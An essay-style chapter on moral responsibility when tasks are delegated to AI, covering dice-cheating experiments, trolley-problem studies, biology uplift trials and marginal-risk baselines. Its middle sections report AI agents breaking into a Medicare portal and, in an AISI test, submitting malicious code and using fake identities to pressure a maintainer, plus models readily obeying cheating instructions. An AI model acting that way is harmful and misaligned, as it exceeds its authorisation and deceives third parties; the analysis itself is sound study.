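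### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and were paid one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

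In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a simple program report them, and each group gave the program instructions in a different way.

| How participants reported | What they had to do to cheat | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the numbers themselves | Type a false number | About 95% |
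| Wrote rules for the program | State a false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | Pick a set of examples that contained false reports | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the program | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

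The 15% figure makes the dial look worse than it was. Only one of its seven settings was perfect accuracy, and the researchers counted anyone who chose another as at least a partial cheat. But the main findings held when they analyzed the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that people pass up profitable lies partly because they don't want to look dishonest, even to themselves. A participant who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has spelled out the lie. Turning a dial towards profit feels more like setting a priority, although this game offered no honest way to earn more. Ease of use, which mattered so much with Grok, is unlikely to be the reason, because typing a false number takes no more effort than typing a true one.

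Vagueness can't fully explain the dishonesty. Participants who wrote rules had to be completely explicit, yet fewer of them were honest than among those who typed the numbers themselves. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps deciding to lie once, in advance, is easier than lying again after each roll.

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so each group should have had about the same mix of honest and dishonest people. The way people gave instructions must therefore have changed what many of them did. A supporter of the value-neutrality thesis can still say that a dial has no values in it. But anyone who says that a tool merely carries out what its user already wanted has to explain why most people who used a keyboard were honest and most who used a dial were not.

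The people who turned the dial are still to blame. Suppose one participant writes a rule to report 6 every time, and another sets the dial to maximum profit. Both collect 60 cents, and both know that their pay depends only on the reported numbers. The second participant tells the same lie in a more comfortable way, and deserves about as much blame as the first.

Outside the laboratory, a vague goal is often innocent. A bakery owner who tells the manager to raise profits isn't asking for underweight loaves, because there are many honest ways to raise profits. Köbis and colleagues mention a harder case, a rent-setting program that engaged in unlawful price fixing. Its makers advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", but a landlord who used it might not have known how it worked. How far a vague instruction excuses the user therefore depends on whether they could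 reasonably expect the machine to use honest methods.

Delegation can make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. They played a game in which a group suffers a shared loss unless its members contribute enough. People can also become more selfish when they delegate to another person instead of a machine. The same paper describes an older experiment in which people chose someone to give away money on their behalf and tended to pick whoever would give the least.

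### Helpers who refuse

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary English, both for another person and for a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%.

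Human and machine helpers differed much more in how often they obeyed. The 975 people recruited to carry out the die-roll instructions would earn more if they complied, but about half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused. Across the dice and tax experiments, people obeyed about 25% to 40% of such instructions, while language models obeyed about 95% in the dice game and 60% in the tax one. The gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and vice versa.

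The four models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often. Explicitly forbidding a model to misreport the rolls also made it much more honest. But likening a model to a human assistant can obscure how much more often the models complied with dishonest requests. A manager who wants false accounts has traditionally needed a bookkeeper willing to write them. If a hundred managers ask for such accounts, and people and machines respond as they did in the dice game, at most about 40 will get them from a person and about 95 from a machine. The managers are equally wicked in both cases, but using the machine results in more than twice as much fraud.

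### Pushing by hand, with a pole and by a switch

Delegating a harmful act also means that somebody else, or something else, physically does it. People seem to care about this even when a person chooses every detail of the act and uses only a simple mechanism. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, studied a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five workmen is to drop a sixth, who is wearing a heavy backpack, off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Joe, a bystander, does this in one of four ways:

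- He pushes the man with his hands.
- He pushes the man with a pole.
- He stands beside the man and opens a trap door with a switch.
- He opens the trap door with a switch some distance away.

Each participant read one version and rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Both trap-door versions scored about 5, and Joe's distance from the man made no significant difference. Whether Joe used his hands or the pole also made no significant difference. But participants found it significantly less acceptable to push the man with the pole than to drop him with the nearby switch. Greene and colleagues call the relevant factor "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim.

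A smaller experiment with 91 people gave a similar result. In the scenario, a speedboat can rescue five drowning swimmers only if it loses a passenger who can't swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, pushing the passenger out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing with an oar scored 2.33. Accelerating so that the passenger fell off the back scored 3.3.

Greene and colleagues then asked whether personal force matters by itself or only together with intention. They reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, which used the same scale as the speedboat experiment.

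| | With personal force | Without personal force |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a means to the good result | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| The harm is only a side effect | 4.53 | 4.25 |

Personal force lowered the average rating by 0.66 when the harm was a means, but when the harm was a side effect, the rating was 0.28 higher with personal force, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The effect of personal force therefore depended on whether the harm was a means or a side effect, contrary to the additive assumption that Kagan criticised.

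Later researchers repeated the experiments in 45 countries. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports that personal force affected judgements in every cultural cluster they studied. The evidence that personal force interacted with intention was clear in the United States and other Western countries but inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

### A moral reason or a bias

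Widespread reactions can be mistaken, as when people all over the world see the moon as bigger near the horizon. The passenger in the speedboat drowns and the pilot has the same aim whether the pilot uses an oar or the throttle. It is hard to see why the source of the force should matter to the passenger, or to anyone deciding whether the act is permissible.

Greene and colleagues use this finding to criticise philosophers who support the doctrine of double effect because it matches our intuitions. If muscle power, which looks morally irrelevant, also affects those intuitions, they are less trustworthy as evidence about intention. Defenders can reply that intention had an effect in the 19 dilemmas even without personal force, though a weaker one. But one of the new experiments found no such effect, so the evidence for this defence is mixed.

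Someone might also defend the reaction to pushing. A person who pushes a man to his death may feel him resist and have to keep going, unlike a person who presses a switch. Greene and colleagues allow that participants may really have been responding to this kind of interaction with the victim. Continuing despite his resistance could be evidence of a callous character. In that case, personal force would affect how much blame Joe deserves, as signs of planning do in a murder, but not whether he may sacrifice the man.

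The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that psychology and neuroscience can't settle such questions alone, because calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a moral judgement. In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), Greene credited this critique with forcing him to sharpen his arguments. Berker's point seems right, but the moral judgement is easy in this case, since hardly anybody would let a killer off because they had used a trap door.

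Even if the difference is a bias, it is unclear whether people judge pushing the man too harshly or dropping him too leniently. The second possibility is more worrying for users of AI agents. They never use personal force, so the harm their agents do may seem milder than it is to them and everyone else. The experiments concerned killing and may not carry over to theft or fraud, but they are a reason not to treat a lack of revulsion as evidence that a delegated wrong is minor.

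### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that one agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from an Australian health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

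The task was harmless, and these accounts give no sign that anybody told the agent to break in. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information, or deleted data. The break-in was still wrong because the Australian government had not authorised it, just as Cara's intrusion into the hospital's network was wrong even though she meant well.

OpenAI's conduct afterwards drew at least as much criticism. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs, but OpenAI didn't tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address for public tip-offs. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), and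 called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026).

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. It didn't blame the agent, and it could hardly have blamed a customer, since it was both the user and the provider.

### A security test that reached real people

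In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran a test in which the user and the provider were separate parties. It ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and six other models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The report lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

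In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result. Nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone, and AISI says the model did so to complete the task.

AISI accepted part of the responsibility. Its staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, both common practice in such tests. They had no real-time monitoring designed to catch this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI also admitted it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Willison thought the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

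Some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the set-up doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies sometimes did the same.

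These findings point to Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company judged the model's behaviour severe. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because, it explained, this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. That is partly reasonable, since someone who hires an electrician doesn't have to tell them not to burgle the neighbours. But AISI was testing the models because nobody yet knew how dangerous they were, so it had less reason than an ordinary customer to rely on their training. AISI (2026) has since said that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

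### Whether anyone is left to blame

If a human researcher had broken into the Medicare portal, most people would blame the researcher first and ask about the employer afterwards. With an agent, it is unclear who should bear the researcher's share of the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for how it works, and its operator for how they use it. A machine that learns can change its own behaviour in ways neither can predict or control. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for what they could not control.

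In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons, imagining an autonomous one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets. The commander sent it into battle, but the weapon itself chose this target, and punishing a machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed, and that armies should not use such weapons, since a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths.

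Both arguments depend on how much someone has to foresee. OpenAI's staff could not have known that an agent would enter that portal on 19 June. But a company that runs agents billions of times can expect rare events. If one run in a hundred million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce about twenty break-ins. A person who fires a gun into a crowd can't predict who will be hit either, and nobody thinks this reduces the blame. Letting an agent research medical spending is far less reckless, but to be blamed, the company still needed to foresee only the kind of harm, not the victim.

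The law has long dealt with owners and employers whose subordinates act unpredictably. English law traditionally held a dog's owner liable for a bite only if the owner knew the dog was dangerous, but anyone who kept a tiger was liable whatever they knew. Before 2026, a developer might have argued that its agents were more like dogs with no history of biting. After the incidents in June and July, that excuse is much weaker for anyone who gives a similar agent open internet access without close supervision.

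Employers generally have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Holding the owners of agents to the same rule would ensure that victims got compensation. Matthias and Sparrow could reply that paying compensation is not the same as deserving blame, and that when an employer is liable, there is usually an employee who does deserve blame. They would be right, so there may be cases in which an agent does harm, its owner pays, and nobody is to blame. That is not always troubling, since people accept that nobody is to blame when a careful driver has a heart attack at the wheel and crashes.

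It would be troubling if people could create such cases on purpose. Participants in the dice experiment were more likely to cheat when they could give instructions without stating the lie. A company might likewise prefer an agent whose methods it doesn't examine. If it chose not to examine them, its ignorance is its own fault, and there is no real gap in responsibility.

Saying that a machine decided something can also hide the people in charge. In its email to the Australian agency, OpenAI wrote that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. That was true, but people at OpenAI had decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and people there took a month to report what they found. Calling the agent a mere tool, however, leaves out what Järviniemi and colleagues discovered, that a model may attack even when it can say who would be harmed.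 Engineers need to know this to prevent another attack. One can therefore say that a model chose its methods without treating it as the one to blame for them.

### What the user and the provider answer for

Delegating a task does not excuse a user for a wrong they asked for, either explicitly or by setting a goal that could only be achieved by doing wrong. If the goal could be reached honestly, blame depends on what the user knew. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to get rid of bad reviews, knowing that it has threatened reviewers before, is reckless if they don't forbid threats. A shopkeeper who had every reason to expect the agent to politely request corrections is not to blame for its first threat, but should still apologise to the reviewer and stop the agent.

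A user can therefore be less to blame than if they had done the same thing by hand. Someone who personally threatens a reviewer has chosen to do so, whereas the second shopkeeper has not. But a threat from a machine is no more acceptable, and it frightens the reviewer just as much.

The provider's duty grows for the same reason. Unlike the maker of a crowbar, the provider of an agent has to decide what it will do when its instructions don't cover a situation. The provider does this through training, limits on what the agent can reach, and rules about when it must stop and ask. Köbis and colleagues add that designers should avoid ways of giving instructions that help users claim ignorance of what the machine will do. For example, an accounting agent could show the user any figure it proposes to change and ask for approval, so that the user would see any lie before approving it.

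Human bookkeepers sometimes refuse to falsify the books. A provider that sells an agent to replace them removes a protection other people relied on, unless it builds the agent to refuse too. xAI didn't do this well enough with Grok, which complied when users asked it to undress people in images. Providers often have records of what their agents did, so they can find victims who don't yet know that anything happened, and they should tell them promptly.

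## AI help with biology and the reply that the information is already available

Public libraries and search engines give people access to textbooks and thousands of papers on virology. Some people conclude that a chatbot's answers about biology can do no harm, because anyone who used them to make a weapon could have found the same facts elsewhere. Moore defended published exploits in much the same way, and others defended Grok by pointing out that fake nudes already existed.

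The argument has two premises, either of which could be false. The factual premise is that the chatbot's help makes almost no difference to what happens, and the moral premise is that a provider does nothing wrong by supplying help that makes no difference.

The factual premise is hard to assess because "available" can mean that the facts are in print somewhere or that a particular person could find, understand and use them. Many people who borrow a library book on violin-making never manage to make a violin. A chatbot can find the relevant page, explain it and suggest why an attempt failed, so it might help someone even if everything it wrote were already in print.

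Other sceptics doubt that a lack of information is what stops amateurs. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) describes their view that the main obstacles are practical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If a chatbot explained biology better than any book, the comparison with a library would fail, but these sceptics could still be right that the chatbot helped very little.

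Early studies tested only what people could write. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest, at the think tank RAND, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without chatbots. Models then improved quickly, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. But nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

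### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant work. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with chatbots blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

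Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but the staff taught no biology. Participants were told what to achieve but had to work out how, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

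The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

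The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05, so the trial found no significant effect on its main measure. The models may have helped people grow cells, but that result was significant only when the researchers left out people who had missed many sessions.

The data do not settle whether the models helped, hindered or had no effect. The 95% interval for the ratio on the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio a great deal.

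The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting many more successes, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because success was so rare, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the models would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The analysis gives an 85.5% probability that the models help at least a little, and makes it unlikely that they more than triple a novice's chance of success.

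Participants with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step than of the group without them. In the cell task, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. This could matter outside the trial, where someone with more than eight weeks might eventually finish.

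Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

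The trial was easier than real weapons work in important ways. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one continuous project, so success would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job alone. The trial was harder in one way, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, both of which a determined attacker could do.

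### What a result from 2025 leaves open

Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in the trial, so it matters why the earlier models helped the novices so little. A better model might help if the novices failed because the advice was bad, but it might not if they failed because they were clumsy.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' chat logs and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed in the practical work. But many of the 56 had ordered several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had begun the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Up to 41% of those 29 completed the task, compared with 21%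 of the original 56.

The 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, so a novice given good advice might not do as well. Still, the logs show that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger effect. Only running one would establish how much larger, because the logs cannot show what the novices would have done with better answers.

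Novices gain far more from models when the work is done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also did better than experts with internet access on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. This is strong evidence against the claim that a chatbot adds nothing to a search engine, but it does not refute sceptics who think that practical skill is the main obstacle. The models often scored higher alone than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

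Models remain unreliable at planning a complete experiment. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a set of tests on designing procedures for assembling and copying DNA, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, at only 30.6%. Its plans tended to be nearly right, with a mistake that an experienced biologist would have caught, and it rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. This limits how much a novice can rely on such a model, but an expert could correct the mistake and use the plan.

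That is one reason why a trial with novices is weak evidence about trained scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). A scientist needs less help with known techniques than a novice does. But if the weapon is a new kind, the comparison with a library fails even for an expert, because no library has instructions for making it.

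Anthropic separates these two dangers in its risk assessments. A model reaches the company's lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached only the lower threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

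Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same verdict, "with some uncertainty". In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, says that models of this class know enough biology for people to misuse them to create dangerous weapons, so the version for general use has extra safeguards.

These judgements are compatible with the trial's results. Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved with models from 2025, whereas Anthropic was judging what newer models could do, partly from the opinions of experts who had tried them. Neither the trial nor these judgements give the probability of an attack. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the biological risk from its models, with their safeguards, as low but not negligible.

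### Compared with what

Hong and colleagues compared people who had models with people who had the internet but no chatbots. This comparison is suited to measuring what AI adds to a library or search engine. A provider cannot use it to work out what its own model adds, because everyone in the model group could use models from all three companies. If one company had withdrawn its model, participants would probably have switched to another.

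The counterfactual impact of a release is the probability of harm with the release minus the probability under a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous task with a search engine, 15% with a rival's model already on the market, and 16% with a new model. The new model adds 11 percentage points compared with a world without AI but only 1 point compared with the world as it is. Both figures are correct. A government can use the larger one to see how much AI has changed the danger, while the provider can use the smaller one to see what its own release would change, as long as the rival's model stays on the market.

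Developers have used different baselines. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the tests its members had adopted by May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. Amazon compared its models with whatever research and tools were publicly available, which now include other companies' models. Under Amazon's approach, a new model can look safer just because rival models have become more dangerous. The Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost".

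Releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. Suppose the yearly chance of some biological catastrophe is 1% without AI, and a developer may release a model only if it adds no more than 0.25 percentage points. Five releases that each add 0.2 points would all meet this limit, but together they would raise the yearly chance to 2%.

| Release | Yearly risk | Added since the last release | Added since the world without AI |
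|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | | |
| Model 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Model 2 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Model 3 | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Model 4 | 1.8% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Model 5 | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |

Each model passes when the developer compares it with its predecessor, but together the models add a full percentage point and double the risk. A single model that added a full point would have failed, so a developer could get around the limit by releasing it in five stages. If the developer compared every model with the world without AI, Model 2 would already fail. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

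A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a world without AI, can also mislead. Suppose a rival has released a model that anyone can download, permanently raising the risk from 1% to 2%. If a new model added nothing to that, the risk would still be one percentage point above the baseline, but blocking the model would deprive honest biologists of a useful tool without making anyone safer. A model that the rival hosts is different, because the rival could improve its filters next month, and a developer who had weakened its own safeguards in the meantime would then be adding to the risk.

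The choice between expressing uplift as a ratio or as a difference also matters. A ratio of 1.42 could mean that 71 people in a hundred succeed instead of 50, or that 142 in a million do instead of 100. Mowshowitz was not especially worried by an estimate of 1.42, because AI speeds up nearly all mental work. He worried more about people doing things they could not previously do at all. A ratio describes that change badly, since any success rate is infinitely many times higher than zero. Ho and Berg found a different problem with a ratio in one of Anthropic's tests. People scored 25% with the internet, and the company's threshold for serious concern was a fivefold improvement, or 125%, which no model could have reached unless scores could exceed 100%.

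Even a large uplift in laboratory skill would not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor, because a person must also want to attack, get materials and avoid the police. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

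### If somebody else would do it anyway

The moral premise matters when a release really changes nothing, for example because the attacker would have got equally good help from a rival's model. In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody developed them, but reasons that somebody else will take the job anyway.

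Glover, who judged acts mainly by their consequences, allowed that this kind of reasoning is sometimes sound. But he thought people used it far too freely, especially when the effects of their acts were small rather than absent. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits then start to feel guilty about leaving anyone hungry, so on the next raid each of them takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all the bowls end up empty.

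Glover concluded that a loss too small to notice counts as a fraction, not as zero. Otherwise, nobody would have done any harm on the second raid. Each bandit took a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch, the same amount he stole the first time. The five models in the table are like the beans, because each has a real effect that is small enough for its developer to ignore.

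In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a case in which the harm is harder to divide among the people who cause it. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases the current through every victim by an amount too small to feel. When they have all pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony. Parfit argued that an act that harms no one by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Each torturer may therefore be acting wrongly even if an increase nobody can feel is not a fraction of a pain, and no one torturer hurts anybody.

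Parfit's answer also covers overdetermined harm, which has more than one sufficient cause. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If this excused them, nobody would have wronged him, which is absurd. Parfit held that they killed him together, because he would have lived if both had held their fire. He counted only the smallest group of which this is true, so a third person who shot and missed is not one of the killers, though still did wrong by trying.

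These cases raise three questions that have different answers:

- **How much harm did each person do?** Each bandit did one lunch's worth. Neither shooter made the difference between life and death, although together they did.
- **How much responsibility does each person bear?** Both shooters are murderers, and neither is less responsible because of the other, as with the bank robber and the getaway driver.
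- **What should each person do, given what the others will do?** Here the others' behaviour can matter a great deal, even if it does not excuse the shooters.

Parfit illustrated the last point with a rescue. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You are one of the four, but if you leave, a fifth person will take your place and you could save 10 other people by yourself. If you counted a quarter of the miners as your share, you would stay, because 25 lives are more than 10. But if you leave, 110 people survive instead of 100. Parfit concluded that you should consider the difference you would make rather than your share of what the group achieves.

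A provider can therefore reasonably consider what its rivals will do before deciding whether to release a model. If the release would help thousands of medical researchers and give attackers nothing new, the provider resembles the rescuer who leaves the platform. A provider that weakens its safeguards only to save money resembles the rescuer much less, because the public gains little to offset the harm if the provider has misjudged the risk.

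The provider should also be careful about treating its rivals' behaviour as fixed. The fifth rescuer will step in regardless of what you expect him to do. But if each shooter fires only because he expects the other to, both predictions come true, even though the two men could have avoided killing anybody by agreeing to put down their guns. Competing developers may be in the same position, with each citing the others as the reason restraint is pointless.

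### Whether developers should judge marginal risk

Developers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues think measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but they are concerned about developers using a competitor's model as the baseline. By October 2025, at least six companies had referred to that approach in their safety policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

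Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". Under a broader policy from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because doing so would add only a small amount of risk. OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025. It said it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

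The case for such provisions is that safeguards slow down a company's work and block some honest biologists. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival in a minute, a developer's strict filters still do both without preventing the attack. The developer may also lose customers to a less careful company.

Some critics reply that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse for endangering other people's lives. They add that only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so each one's share of the total risk remains large. If three developers are equally dangerous, each one's third of an unacceptable total may still be an unacceptable risk.

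Whether a developer adds a third of the risk depends on how the risks are related. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. With two developers it would be 1.99%, so the third adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third of the total. If each had an 80% chance, the total would be 99.2% with three developers and 96% with two, so the third would add only 3.2 points. The objection is therefore correct for small independent risks but not for very large ones, where a catastrophe is almost certain even without the third developer.

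The risks are often not independent. If there is one attacker, who will use whichever model is on offer and would do equally well with any of them, the second and third models add nothing. This is the situation that Anthropic's and OpenAI's provisions assume. Williams and colleagues describe three conditions that it depends on:

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Attackers know that the rival's model can help them | They may have heard only of the more famous model |
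| They can easily switch to it | It may be harder to use, especially if they have to run it themselves |
| Using both models is no better than using one | Each may be good at something the other does badly |

They think the last condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. An attacker might use one model to plan an experiment and another to find mistakes in the plan. In that case, a developer that matched its competitor's weak safeguards would give the attacker something new, even if its model were no more capable than the competitor's.

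Accidents are different again, because their number depends on how many people use a model. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a second company that adopts the same poor safeguards for its own ten million users would harm about ten more people, however many the first company has already harmed.

A developer must also find out how dangerous its competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, which is difficult from outside and can be difficult even from inside. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological filters were off for 11 months on conversations between its models and contractors. Mowshowitz explains that this traffic, from about 50,000 people, was exempt because it was labeled as internal use. A competitor that studied Anthropic's published policies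 that year would have overestimated its safeguards. The opposite mistake, underestimating a rival's safeguards, is the one that could lead a developer to weaken its own without good reason.

Even if every developer measured the risks correctly, the practice could lower standards across the industry. One careless company could set the accepted level of risk for all the others, and small increases could accumulate unnoticed, as they do with the five models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's policy for making its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers.

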